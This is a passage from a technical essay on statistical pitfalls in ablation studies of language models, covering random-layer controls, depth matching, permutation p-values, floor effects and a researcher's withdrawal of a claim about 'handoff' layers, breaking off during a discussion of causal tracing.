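On some measures an extra ablation can push the result either way, whereas every extra removal so far has either done more harm or made little difference. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, arranged tokens in a ring and had a model repeatedly replace each token with a prediction based on its neighbours. Two copies of the ring differed at first by one token and used the same random numbers. One measure, called ignition, was how often this difference took hold and spread.

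In the fully trained model, ablating a block of early attention layers reduced ignition from 0.977 to 0.181. Ablating any one of five other attention layers in addition to the block raised ignition again, by up to 0.33. This might suggest that removing more of a damaged model increases ignition.

The pattern did not hold when Vera Zúñiga repeated the test on versions of the model saved earlier in training. In one of them, ignition was 0.581 after the first ablation. Ablating one further layer lowered it to 0.397, while ablating a different one raised it to 0.781. In the fully trained model, ablating either layer had raised ignition.

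If ablating a further layer had a fixed effect on ignition, a model whose ignition started 0.1 higher would also end 0.1 higher. Across five saved versions, it ended only about 0.06 higher after ablating one layer and 0.07 higher after ablating the other. The extra ablation moved ignition part of the way towards a middle value, so it rose or fell depending on where it started. This contradicts the assumption that each layer has a fixed effect, although ignition is an unusual measure and the test covered a single model family.

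In the same experiments, Vera Zúñiga compared single and joint ablations by measuring how quickly the difference between the two rings grew. Ablating any single attention layer changed this rate by no more than the random variation between runs, but ablating eight layers together raised it by 0.345. The 24 single effects added up to −0.224. The negative sign may mean little, because a sum of 24 noisy numbers is itself noisy, but the single effects still did not predict the joint increase.

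### Dividing by the number of layers

In the GSM8K experiment, dividing the joint drop by nine gives 3.8 points per layer, but even the least damaging single edit, to layer 17, caused a drop of 4.9 points. A researcher who corrected for dose by division would therefore conclude that the nine layers matter less on average when edited together than layer 17 does alone.

The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure damage. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so effects that add in loss multiply in perplexity. Suppose that removing either of two layers adds 0.5 to the loss, and removing both adds 1. The interaction in loss is zero. But if perplexity starts at 10, it rises by 6.5 after each single removal and by 17.2 after the joint one, which gives an interaction of about +4.2.

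Whether damage is measured in perplexity or loss can reverse the conclusion about which layers matter more. In Borobia and colleagues' figures for a small Qwen model, the rise in perplexity averages about 103 per layer for the 6 ordinary attention layers and 14,907 per layer for the 18 linear ones, so the linear layers appear far more important. Converted to loss, the same figures give a rise of 0.73 per ordinary layer and 0.58 per linear layer, so the ordinary layers appear more important.

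A more complex formula is unlikely to fix the correction. It would have to account for positive and negative interactions within the same model, the spacing of the layers, and a degree of self-repair that changes with model size. Estimating these would require joint ablations anyway. It is simpler to compare the damage from removing five target layers with the damage from removing five other layers, measured on the same scale.

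## Does removing the same number of random layers settle the question?

Comparing the removal of five target layers with the removal of five others keeps the number of layers equal, but the result depends on which five others the researcher picks. Researchers usually address this by picking many comparison sets at random. This count-matched random control can rule out the number of layers as an explanation, but it doesn't control for depth, and a single critical layer can dominate the result.

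### Ranking the target among random sets

Suppose a target set contains k layers. The researcher draws R random sets of k layers, removes each set in turn from the intact model, and measures the damage on the same test. (If the target layers are neighbours, the random sets should be windows of equal width, because blocks tend to do more damage than scattered layers.) The R results form a null, the spread of damage to expect if the choice of layers made no difference. The researcher then counts b, the number of random sets that did at least as much damage as the target, and computes a p-value:

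p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The formula comes from counting ranks. The target and the R random sets make R + 1 sets. If the target is no different from a random draw, it is equally likely to take any of the R + 1 ranks, so its chance of coming first is 1/(R + 1), and its chance of coming first or second is 2/(R + 1).

With R random sets, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(R + 1), however much damage removing the target does. The minimum is 0.25 with 3 sets and 0.17 with 5. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 sets, and with exactly 19, removing the target must do more damage than removing any of them.

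Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using b/R, the share of random sets that did at least as much damage as the target, as the p-value makes false positives more common. With 20 random sets, b/R is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1. For a target that is no different from a random draw, this happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, almost double the intended 5%. b/R can also be zero, which a valid p-value cannot be here because the target is itself one of the sets that could have been drawn.

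Nineteen draws are a minimum and often too few. If only 2% of all possible sets do more damage than the target, the target will do more damage than all 19 random sets 68% of the time (0.98^19), so about a third of such experiments would miss the effect.

### One random draw in a small Qwen model

Borobia and colleagues ran a count-matched control on Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model with 18 linear-attention layers and 6 ordinary attention layers. Removing the 6 ordinary layers raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 625. When they instead removed 6 layers at random, in five separate draws, perplexity averaged 41,154, 66 times as high. At face value, removing the ordinary attention layers harms the model far less than removing six random layers.

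Nearly all of that gap came from one draw, which included layer 0, the model's first layer, and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four draws averaged 350. Without the layer 0 draw, the order reverses, because 625 is 1.8 times as high as 350. Borobia and colleagues report this draw and advise caution about the comparison.

Ranking the sets would have prevented the misreading. Four perplexities that average 350 add up to 1,400, so at most two of them can be as high as the targeted removal's 625. At least two of the five random sets therefore did less damage than the targeted removal. The p-value for the claim that removing the attention layers is unusually harmless is then at least 3/6, or 0.5.

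The gap also shrinks if we average the five losses instead of the perplexities, because one very bad draw dominates an average of perplexities. Converting the average loss back gives the random draws a perplexity of at most about 1,250. This reduces the ratio to the attention layers' perplexity from 66 to at most about 2.

A random set of 6 layers out of 24 has a 6/24, or 25%, chance of including any given layer, so the draw with layer 0 was not unusual. The table shows what five draws would give if every set with layer 0 had a perplexity of 204,370 and every other set had one of 350.

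| Draws out of five that contain layer 0 | Probability | Average perplexity | Ratio to the targeted removal (625) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 350 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 40% | 41,154 | 66 |
| 2 | 26% | 81,958 | 131 |
| 3 or more | 10% | 122,762 or more | 196 or more |

Repeating the experiment exactly, but with new random numbers, would have about a 24% chance of reversing the conclusion and about a 37% chance of at least roughly doubling the reported ratio.

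The same draw affects a comparison between models. Borobia and colleagues also removed 6 random layers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer that also has 24 layers. Perplexity rose to about 641,000 times its starting value on average, compared with about 5,400 times in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The researchers suggest that mixing two kinds of layer makes a model more tolerant of damage. But without the draw that contained layer 0, the first layer, the average for Qwen3.5-0.8B would be about 46 times. The comparison is fair only if layer 0 was removed equally often from both models. Removing the same layer numbers from both would guarantee this.

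Layer 0 cannot explain the result for the 18 linear layers. Removing them gave a perplexity of 268,337, while removing 18 random layers gave 1,748,920 on average over five draws. The target always includes layer 0 and a random set includes it only 75% of the time, so layer 0 should have made the target look worse than the random sets, not better. The gap is still hard to interpret, because both removals left a model that predicts text about as badly as uniform guessing or worse. A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of 250,000 the same probability would have a perplexity of 250,000. Above that level, the gap may only measure how heavily the broken models concentrate probability on wrong tokens.

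### Matching depth as well as number

The six attention layers could never have included layer 0, which uses linear attention. The random sets therefore differed from the target both in layer type and in how often they contained a critical early layer. A control meant to test layer type has to remove the second difference.

In a second model from the same study, Falcon-H1-0.5B, the effect of removing a fixed number of parts depended heavily on their depth. The model has 36 blocks, each with an attention part and a Mamba part that work side by side. Borobia and colleagues removed the Mamba parts from one third of the blocks at a time and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy fell from 56.8% to 25.5% when they chose the early third, to 45.4% for the middle third and to 53.8% for the late third.

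One remedy is to choose each control layer from about the same depth as the target layer it replaces. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, every fourth layer uses ordinary attention, starting with layer 3. For each attention layer, a researcher could remove an immediate neighbour instead, such as layer 2 or 4 in place of layer 3. The last attention layer has only one neighbour because it is also the model's final layer. The other five have two each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible control sets, none containing layer 0. Running all 32 would allow a p-value as low as 1/33, or about 0.03.

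A looser match would bring the problem back. If the researcher could replace each attention layer with any of the three linear layers just before it, there would be 729 control sets, but a third of them would contain layer 0, a larger share than with no depth matching. Matching on average depth, or within broad depth bands, does not help when importance changes abruptly from one layer to the next.

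The other remedy is to treat critical layers separately. The researcher removes layer 0 alone and measures the effect, then leaves it out of both the target set and the pool of controls. If the target set has to include layer 0, as when removing all 18 linear layers, every control set should include it too. To find the critical layers, the researcher first removes each layer alone, but which layers turn out to be critical depends on the measure. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing attention layer 15 alone lowered accuracy most on two multiple-choice tests, followed by removing layer 0.

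Falcon-H1 makes depth matching easy because every block contains both types of component. The model solved none of 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K when the attention parts were removed from the middle third of its blocks, and 14 when the Mamba parts were removed from the same blocks. The two ablations did almost the same damage on MMLU, with accuracies of 44.1% and 45.4%. Neither the number of parts removed nor their depth can explain the difference in mathematics, so it is better evidence about component type than any of the perplexity comparisons. The attention parts may still have been adding longer vectors to the residual stream, but that alone would probably have affected MMLU too.

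### When every score is near the floor

Borobia and colleagues also compared targeted and random removals on five benchmarks, using three random draws per comparison. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the two kinds of removal gave nearly the same average scores.

| Layers removed | Average score, targeted | Average score, random |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (all linear attention) | 0.202 | 0.199 |
| 6 (all ordinary attention) | 0.210 | 0.206 |

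They conclude that accuracy depends strongly on how many layers are removed and where, and not only on their type. But the agreement is weak evidence for this, because a model that guessed would get almost the same score. Three of the benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag) offer four options per question, so guessing scores about 0.25. On GSM8K, guessing scores about zero. TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, has a varying number of options. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, gives a guessing score of 0.226 for the single-answer version of TruthfulQA. The average of the five is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.226) / 5 = 0.195.

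The intact model averaged 0.476, so all four ablations removed nearly everything the benchmarks could detect. Any two ablations that are severe enough will both score at the floor, whichever layers they remove, so we can't infer from their matching scores that the choice of layers makes no difference.

Averaging the five benchmarks obscured the result on HellaSwag, the only one where the score could still fall. Without its ordinary attention layers, the model scored 0.341 on this 2,000-question test of common sense, well above the 0.25 expected from guessing. That 9-point difference adds less than 2 points to the five-benchmark average. Comparing the targeted and random removals on HellaSwag alone would have been more informative.

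Floor effects can also make one layer range look special for a task. In Falcon-H1, removing the middle attention parts reduced the GSM8K score to zero, and removing the early ones left only 2 of the 50 problems solved. Borobia and colleagues suggest that middle attention is critical for mathematical reasoning in particular, but the test can't show which range matters more because both scores are at or near the lowest possible value.

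A graded measure avoids this problem. Huang tested GPT-2 small on a copying task, where its accuracy was 99.5%, and on simple addition, where it was 0%. Because accuracy on addition could not fall further, any ablation that lowered accuracy on copying would have seemed to affect copying alone. Huang instead measured the log-probability the model gave the right answer, which can fall even when the model never answers correctly. On that measure, ablating the five selected heads harmed copying more than addition by 0.139 nats (units of natural logarithm), but random sets of heads produced a difference at least that large often enough to give a p-value of 0.078.

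### Drawing control heads from the same layers

Depth is much easier to match for attention heads than for whole layers. Huang selected three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11. The layer-matched control replaced each with an unselected head from the same layer. This leaves 84 possible choices in layer 0 and 11 in each of the other two layers, or 10,164 control sets, enough for a precise p-value.

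Removing the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies its probability by about two thirds. The average drop was 0.029 nats for 1,000 control sets drawn from the whole model and 0.051 nats for 1,000 layer-matched sets. The layer-matched average was higher, as we would expect when four of the five target heads are in the first two layers. No control set came close to the drop from the target heads, so the p-value was 1/1,001 in both cases.

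Huang ranked all 144 heads on 100 prompts, then obtained those figures by measuring the top five on another 100. Without this split, the comparison would favour the top five, because the top of any ranking includes heads that scored high by chance on those prompts as well as heads that really matter. Randomly chosen controls get no such boost on average. The same precaution applies to layers that a researcher has picked because removing them did the most damage.

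Huang ablated each head alone and averaged the effects, so 2,000 control sets required no extra runs of the model. This shortcut would not be valid for a claim about removing five heads together, because the joint damage often differs from the sum of the damage from single removals.

*Thought Anchors* removed many "receiver heads" together from a version of Qwen-14B trained to reason step by step. These heads focus their attention on a few sentences in the model's earlier reasoning. They are more common in late layers, so the control heads came from the same layers. The model attempted each of 32 mathematics problems 16 times. With no heads removed, it answered correctly 64.1% of the time.

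| Heads removed (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 512 receiver heads lowered the score by 36.4 points, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it by 26.8. About three quarters of the drop therefore did not depend on the heads being receiver heads. The 9.6-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but that p-value is based on variation across the 32 problems, not on ranking the receiver heads among many control sets.

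Even with 40 heads per layer, some late layers had too few non-target heads to serve as controls, because more than half of their heads were among the 512 targets. For those layers, the researchers used the heads with the lowest receiver scores and accepted some overlap between the two sets. If 60% of a layer's heads are targets, for instance, at least 20% of its heads must belong to both sets. Overlap makes the two sets more alike and probably hides part of a true difference. The problem is worse for a researcher who removes 18 of 24 layers, because any other set of 18 must include at least 12 of the same layers.

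Control heads from the same layers can still differ in how much their removal perturbs the model. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), removing one head did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with similarly large output weights.

### How many draws are enough?

Many studies compare their chosen heads with a single random set. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) measured how misleading one such set can be, using models that answer questions about recordings of six speakers. Das forced heads to attend to one speaker, rather than ablating them, and checked whether the model then described that speaker. In Ultravox, the 29 chosen heads succeeded in 38.3% of trials. Five control sets, each with the same number of heads in every layer as the chosen set, succeeded in between 0.8% and 65.0%. A researcher who drew only one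 of these sets could have found the chosen heads much better or much worse than the control. In Qwen2-Audio, five control sets of 34 heads all fell between 13.3% and 15.8%.

Researchers often compute error bars by resampling the test questions many times and reporting how much the difference between target and control varies. Das points out that this keeps the control heads fixed, so the error bars leave out the largest source of variation, the choice of heads. Testing one control set on more questions measures that set more precisely but gives no information about other sets.

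A single draw can be adequate if the controls have almost no effect. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated a layer-matched head control with eight more draws. In OLMo 1B, the results varied by about one percentage point and stayed close to the intact model's score, so the original draw had been representative. In Pythia 1B, the differences between draws dominated the result, and it took several draws to find out which case applied to each model.

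Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, compared two kinds of intervention on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They used 12 methods of picking the 100 heads that attend most to the relevant part of an image. For both interventions, the controls were layer-matched random sets of heads, 20 for each method.

In the first test, Kadir and Sonntag blocked the chosen heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. It fell by 0.116 and 0.126 for the best two methods, while the random sets averaged close to zero. In the second test, they forced the heads to attend to one part of the image and measured how strongly the answer followed. None of the 12 sets did significantly better than its random controls. One of the two best sets from the first test scored 0.148, and its controls averaged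 0.147, with single random sets from the same layers ranging from −0.34 to 0.84. The model therefore relied on the chosen heads more than on others from the same layers, but there was no sign that they were better for steering its answers, at least at the strength tested.

Twelve comparisons also require more draws than one, because the more sets a researcher tests, the more likely it is that one of them beats its controls by luck. Kadir and Sonntag corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 20 draws the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, and multiplying by 12 gives 0.57, so no result could have passed. They therefore drew 250 random sets for the two best methods. Both targets beat all 250, for a corrected p-value of 12/251, or 0.048. Five other methods had also beaten all 20 of their random sets, but they could not pass the correction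 without more draws.

A study with T target sets needs at least 20 × T − 1 random sets per target for even the smallest p-value to pass at 0.05. For 12 targets, that is 239 random sets per target.

### Random sets with rare, severe damage

More draws do not always make the average and standard deviation reliable. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, in the code-writing model OpenCoder-1.5B. For each of 16 elements of Python, such as the "try" statement, Wilam zeroed the 5% of neurons that responded to it most strongly, and compared this with zeroing random sets of the same size, about 7,400 neurons each. Wilam measured the rise in loss at places where Python's grammar fixes the next token.

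Most random sets did little damage, but a few included neurons that the model depends on heavily. The distribution of damage therefore had a long tail, and its standard deviation kept growing as Wilam drew more sets. Suppose that one random set in 200 does severe damage. A study with 20 draws will miss such sets 90% of the time and report a small standard deviation. A study with 200 draws will probably include at least one and report a much larger standard deviation. Dividing the target's effect by the standard deviation would then give a different answer in each study, although the model and the target are the same.

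The Qwen figures show how badly this can distort a result. Assume again that a quarter of random sets contain layer 0 and give a perplexity of 204,370, and that the rest give 350. Over many draws, the mean is then about 51,400 and the standard deviation about 88,300. A target set without layer 0 that gave a perplexity of 3,500, ten times that of comparable sets, would still lie half a standard deviation below the mean. A target with layer 0 would lie 1.7 standard deviations above it. A normal distribution would give that second target a p-value of about 0.04, but the correct value is about 0.25, because a quarter of random sets do just as much damage.

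Wilam therefore avoided the standard deviation. One analysis counted the Python elements, out of 16, for which removing the target neurons did more damage than removing the average random set. At the end of the model's main training, there were 14, with a median excess loss of 0.40 nats. If the target were equally likely to fall on either side of the average, a count of 14 or more would occur about 0.2% of the time.

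When a few random sets do severe damage, they pull the random average above the damage from a typical set. This makes comparison with the average a demanding test of whether a target is especially harmful, but a less suitable test of whether it is harmless. In the Qwen experiment, the targeted removal did far less damage than the random average, even though it did more than at least two of the five random sets.

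The other analysis ranked each target among 320 random sets by damage. A rank depends only on how many random sets did more damage than the target, not on how much more. For 8 of the 16 elements, removing the target did more damage than removing any random set, which gave the smallest possible p-value, 1/321. Multiplying that by 16 to correct for the number of tests gives 0.0498, so 320 draws were just enough for these results to pass the 0.05 threshold.

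## What happened when one study matched the number of layers?

Version 1 of James Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps*, from May 2026, compared several target layers with a single control layer and found a large advantage for the targets. In version 2, from August 2026, Henry matched the number of layers by giving each target its own control at about the same depth. The advantage disappeared, and Henry withdrew the claim based on it.

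### What Henry removed and measured

Henry removed one concept at a time from the residual stream at chosen layers, rather than skipping whole layers. The study covers 17 concepts, such as negation, certainty and deception, with about 250 pairs of short passages for each. The passages in each pair share a topic, but only one strongly expresses the concept.

To find a concept's direction at a given layer, Henry averages the residual stream over the passages that express the concept, does the same for the others, and subtracts one average from the other. Scaled to a length of 1, this difference is the direction u. The ablation removes whatever part of the stream lies along u and keeps the rest:

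h′ = h − (h·u)u

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and passages with the concept average (5, 2) while those without it average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so u is (1, 0), and the ablation sets the first number to zero. Both averages become (0, 2), so they no longer differ at that layer. But later layers still receive the rest of the stream, and they can write the difference back.

The outcome is the separation between the two classes of passages that remains at the model's last layer, as a percentage of the separation without ablation. A lower percentage means a more effective ablation. An ablation near the end of the network leaves fewer layers to restore the separation, so depth can affect the result even if the chosen layer has no special role.

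The choice of layers comes from a companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026), which plots separation layer by layer and divides the network at the low points between the peaks. Each resulting stretch of layers is a concept allocation zone. The concept's direction turns within a zone, with an average cosine of 0.285 (about 73 degrees) between the directions at the first and last layers.

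The handoff layer is the first layer after a zone, or the model's last layer if the zone runs to the end. Most concepts have several zones and so several handoff layers. In *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, a post announcing version 1, Henry recommended reading concepts at the handoff layer because their directions have stopped turning by then.

### The original control

Version 1 compared ablation at the handoff layer with ablation at the layer where separation peaks. The handoff layer did at least as well in 268 of 391 model-concept pairs (68.5%). However, a handoff layer can never come before the peak of its zone, so depth could explain the advantage.

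Henry therefore added a control layer at the same relative depth as the handoff layer, using the concept's direction as estimated at that control layer. Ablation at the handoff layers did better than the control in 329 of 374 pairs (88.0%) and removed 32.5 percentage points more of the separation on average. In version 1, Henry took this as confirmation that the effect depended on the direction having settled, and not just on depth.

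When Henry repeated this design for version 2, the result looked even stronger. Ablating the handoff layers had the larger effect in 361 of 382 pairs (94.5%), by an average of 41.9 points. But the targeted ablation covered all of a concept's handoff layers, 2.57 on average, while the control covered only one layer. The control layer also matched the depth of only the shallowest handoff layer. Its average depth was 0.363, compared with 0.639 for all the handoff layers and 0.958 for the deepest of them.

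The deepest handoff layer is always the model's last layer, because every concept's final zone runs to the end of the network. (Henry numbers layers from zero, so the last layer of a 24-layer model has a depth of 23/24, or 0.958.) The targeted ablation therefore always removed the concept's direction at the same layer where Henry measured separation. The control ablation removed it early enough that nearly two thirds of the network could still rebuild the direction. We should therefore expect a large gap between the two ablations even if handoff layers have no special role.

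### One control layer per site

In the corrected version, each handoff layer has its own control layer at about the same depth, so the number of ablated sites is the same in the handoff and control conditions.

| Control | Pairs won by the handoff layers | Mean advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, version 1 | 329 of 374 (88.0%) | +32.5 |
| One layer, repeated for version 2 | 361 of 382 (94.5%) | +41.9 |
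| One layer per site, matched in depth | 263 of 493 (53.3%) | −5.7 |

The 493 pairs come from 29 models, with 17 pairs each, and results from the same model tend to be similar. Henry therefore calculated a win rate for each model and found no detectable difference between these rates and 50% (p = 0.456). Version 2 withdraws the claim that ablating at the handoff layers removes substantially more separation than ablating elsewhere at comparable depth.

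The corrected comparison covers 111 pairs that the original design left out, but they can't explain the fall in the win rate. Even if the handoff layers had lost all 111, they would have won at most 263 of the original 382 pairs, or 69%, compared with 94.5% in the original comparison.

The negative mean comes mostly from two models, GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, with average differences of −73.1 and −145.0 points, so it doesn't show that the control layers were better. In these models, ablation at the handoff layers often increased separation, for reasons Henry could not establish. Without these two models, the mean advantage is +1.9 points.

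Henry also excluded two Gemma-2 models, for which 250 pairs of passages were too few to estimate a stable direction. In the smaller one, directions estimated from two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.760, compared with 0.966 to 0.975 in seven other models. Among the remaining 25 models, the handoff layers won 61.2% of pairs by an average of 3.6 points (p = 0.037). Henry does not claim even this smaller advantage, because only one of the eight analyses, which combined four selections of models with two ways of summarizing each model's results, had a p-value below 0.05.

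Real effects in individual models could still average out to near zero. The handoff layers outperformed their neighbours for all 17 concepts in three models, by an average of 20.4 points in Pythia-1B, 19.0 in OPT-125M and 11.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Phi-2, which has no known measurement problem, they did so for only 2 concepts. So the choice between neighbouring layers may matter in some models, but the handoff rule does not reliably pick the better ones.

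A cleaner control would use only non-handoff layers beyond the concept's zones, where the concept's direction should have settled. Only 40 of the 493 pairs allowed this, because no layers remain after the final zone. The handoff layers outperformed the controls in 16 of those 40 pairs, but 17 of the 40 came from OPT-350M, whose stored data lacked an entry for one layer, and the other 23 came from five other small models.

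In the other 453 pairs, at least one control layer was inside a zone. If probing a direction while it is still turning were a serious handicap, these controls should have been easier to beat. The handoff layers won 54.5% of the time. This makes it less likely that the failure came from controls being too similar to the targets, although the zones depend on software settings that Henry did not check against any independent measure.

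### How much was due to number and how much to depth?

The corrected control changed both the number of sites and their depth. These two differences, along with the looser rule for choosing controls, accounted for most of the original gap, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The original design ablated one site on each side in only two pairs, because the others had more than one handoff layer. In those two pairs, the advantage was 6.3 points instead of 41.9. Both came from OPT-350M, and Henry gives them no weight because of the defect in that model's data.

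The subset ablations are more informative. In Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, Henry tested every combination of a concept's handoff layers. A concept with three handoff layers has seven combinations: each layer alone, each pair, and all three together. The table gives the results for concepts with at least two handoff layers.

| Model | Concepts tested | Deepest site was the best single site | All sites beat the best single site | Mean gain from ablating all sites, in points |
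|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 15 | 15 | 0 | −10.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 11 | 0 | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 13 | +6.1 |

In the first two models, ablating all sites removed less separation than ablating the best single site, so a larger number of sites can't explain an advantage over one well-placed site there. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the extra sites added only 6.1 points on average. The deepest site was the most effective for 40 of the 42 concepts, so depth probably explains more of the original gap than number does. This is a reasonable inference, but it rests on only three of the 29 models and doesn't measure how much each factor contributes.

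It would be odd for extra ablations to protect a concept, and Henry suspects an artefact. The directions were estimated in the intact model, so the one stored for a later site may no longer fit after an earlier ablation changes the stream. The later ablation would then remove less. Ablating only the shallower sites changed what was left at the deepest one for 37 of the 42 concepts. Re-estimating each later direction after the earlier ablations would test this explanation, but Henry has not done so.

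The artefact matters for deciding whether the sites duplicate each other or work together, which is another case of joint effects not adding up. It matters less for the original control. If that comparison used stored directions in the same way, its extra sites would have had the same problem, and they could not have contributed much in these models, whatever the reason.

### Random windows of the same width

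Henry also compared ablation at the handoff layer with ablation of randomly placed windows of the same width in 13 models, using 30 random windows per concept in six models and 50 in the other seven. The effect at the handoff layer exceeded the random-window null in 169 of 221 cases (76.5%), and the median effect was 1.68 times that of the random windows.

The three models that failed the test were GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. In each, the handoff layer beat the null for only 6 of 17 concepts. GPT-2's result is uninterpretable because ablation tends to increase separation in that model, but that explanation does not apply to the Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the handoff layer had beaten the peak layer for 9 of 17 concepts, so beating the peak layer did not guarantee beating a random window.

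Beating the null is also a weak standard here, because a result can meet it without beating nearly all the windows. The p-value was below 0.05 in only 41 of the 221 cases (18.6%). Even that count may be slightly too high, because Henry seems to have calculated the p-values without the added 1 that Phipson and Smyth recommend. The median p-values that Henry lists, such as 0.067 and 0.220, are multiples of 1/30 or 1/50, as they would be without that correction.

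The random windows match the handoff layer in width but not in depth. A random window lies about halfway through the network on average, while handoff layers tend to come late, with a median depth of 0.94 for a concept's most prominent zone. The handoff layer could therefore beat a random window simply because fewer layers follow it.

Henry's results for individual models support this explanation. In the same 13 models, the handoff layers beat the depth-matched controls in 105 of 221 comparisons (47.5%). Without GPT-2 and the one Gemma-2 model, they beat the random windows in 147 of 187 comparisons (78.6%) but the depth-matched controls in only 104 (55.6%). The contrast is clearest in Phi-2, whose handoff layer beat the random windows for 16 of 17 concepts, while its handoff layers beat the depth-matched controls for 2. The two tests ablate different numbers of sites, so the contrast isn't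 purely an effect of depth, but it gives little reason to restore the withdrawn claim.

### What survived

The result that held up best is about which direction Henry removed, not which layer. Across 472 pairs in the 29 models, ablating the concept's direction at the handoff layer removed 66.3% of the separation on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. In every pair, ablating the concept's direction removed more of the separation than ablating any of the ten random directions.

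This rules out that removing any direction would have the same effect, but it is an easy test to pass. In a stream with d dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/d of a vector's squared length, which is 0.05% when d is 2,048. Version 1 reported that the concept's direction was typically 377 times as effective as a random one, and presented this ratio as a measure of specificity. Version 2 withdraws that use because the ratio grows with the width of the model. Removing the direction of a different concept would be a stricter control.

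Version 1 had also used the random directions to argue that depth could not explain the handoff layer's advantage over the peak. But both sides of that comparison removed the concept's own direction. The random directions show only that the choice of direction matters, so they can't show whether the location does. Version 2 drops the argument.

In the larger set of models, ablation at the handoff layer still removed more separation than ablation at the peak layer in 341 of 493 pairs (69.2%), and the difference was significant across models (p = 0.0013). Henry now attributes most of this advantage to depth. The companion paper gives some further reason to doubt that there is one best place to intervene. The results did not support Henry's prediction that ablation would work best in the middle of a zone, and in some models the effect hardly depended on the layer.

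A separate check suggests that the advantage over the peak belongs to a broad region of the network, and that the exact handoff layer is not important. Henry split the passages for each concept in half, chose the handoff layer with one half and tested it on the other. The two halves led to the same layer in only 55.2% of pairs, but the handoff layer still beat the peak in 112 of 134 pairs, compared with 113 when Henry chose and tested it on the same half. So the advantage did not come from choosing and testing the layer on the same passages.

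All these tests measure separation inside the model. Henry designed an experiment to test whether the ablations change what models write, but has not run it at scale. So even the 66.3% figure doesn't show that the ablated direction controls behaviour.

### Other withdrawn claims

Appendix E of version 2 lists the other changes, one of which affects the meaning of the original control. Version 1 described the handoff layer as the point where the direction's rotation falls below a threshold, and credited this "settling criterion" with the 32.5-point advantage. The software had no such threshold and had always taken the handoff layer from the boundary of the zone, so the control could not have tested the settling criterion even with equal numbers of layers.

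Version 1 also wrongly stated that Henry scored each ablation at the layer where he applied it, when he had scored all of them at the last layer. This error hid the advantage that late ablations have.

Version 1 also claimed that directions stay stable after a zone ends, based on an average cosine of 0.942 between the direction at the end of each zone and the direction at the handoff layer. For a concept's final zone, the end of the zone is the handoff layer, so the cosine is always 1. Excluding those cases and averaging consistently gives 0.828. Henry has not measured whether the direction remains stable beyond that single step.

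Version 1 attributed some patterns to differences in architecture. Of its twenty models, 11 of the 13 with ordinary multi-head attention favoured the handoff layer over the peak, compared with 2 of the 7 with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values (p = 0.022). With 29 models, the figures were 13 of 17 and 6 of 9 (p = 0.462). The added models account for only part of this change, because the verdict also changed for three of the original twenty when Henry measured them again.

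The original control had two exceptions, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B, where the control layer did better on average. In version 1, Henry attributed both to sliding-window attention, which limits how far back a model can attend. Mistral-7B-v0.3 does not use sliding-window attention, and Henry now leaves that exception unexplained.

Henry also withdrew the claim that the method works better in models above about 400 to 500 million parameters. In Pythia-160M, one of the small models, the handoff layer won for 59% of concepts in version 1 but only 29% in version 2, although both versions used the same number of passages. Henry had overwritten the earlier results and could not find the cause. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much the other models' results would change, including the three in which the handoff layers won for every concept.

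## Does patching several neighbouring layers exaggerate localization?

Henry's original control compared several ablated layers with one. A similar mismatch can arise in patching, when researchers copy activations into a window of neighbouring layers but plot the result at the middle layer. The plot's peak can be much higher than the effect of patching any single layer, and it can't show which layer in the window is responsible. But patching a window can also reveal a function that several layers share and that is hardly visible in any one of them.

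### Causal tracing

The best-known example is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to find where language models recall facts. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle". In a clean run, the researchers store its activations. In a corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer, which usually makes the model lose the answer. In a third run, they use the same corrupted input but restore some of the stored activations. The effect of a restoration is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

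effect = P(answer, corrupted input with restoration) − P(answer, corrupted input)

Across 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly, this probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, leaving about 18.5 percentage points for patching to recover.

Restoring the residual stream at one layer and one token could recover much of this. At the last token of the subject, the effect was largest at layer 15, averaging 8.7 points. But this is a large dose for a single patch, because the stream at layer 15 already contains everything earlier layers added to that token.

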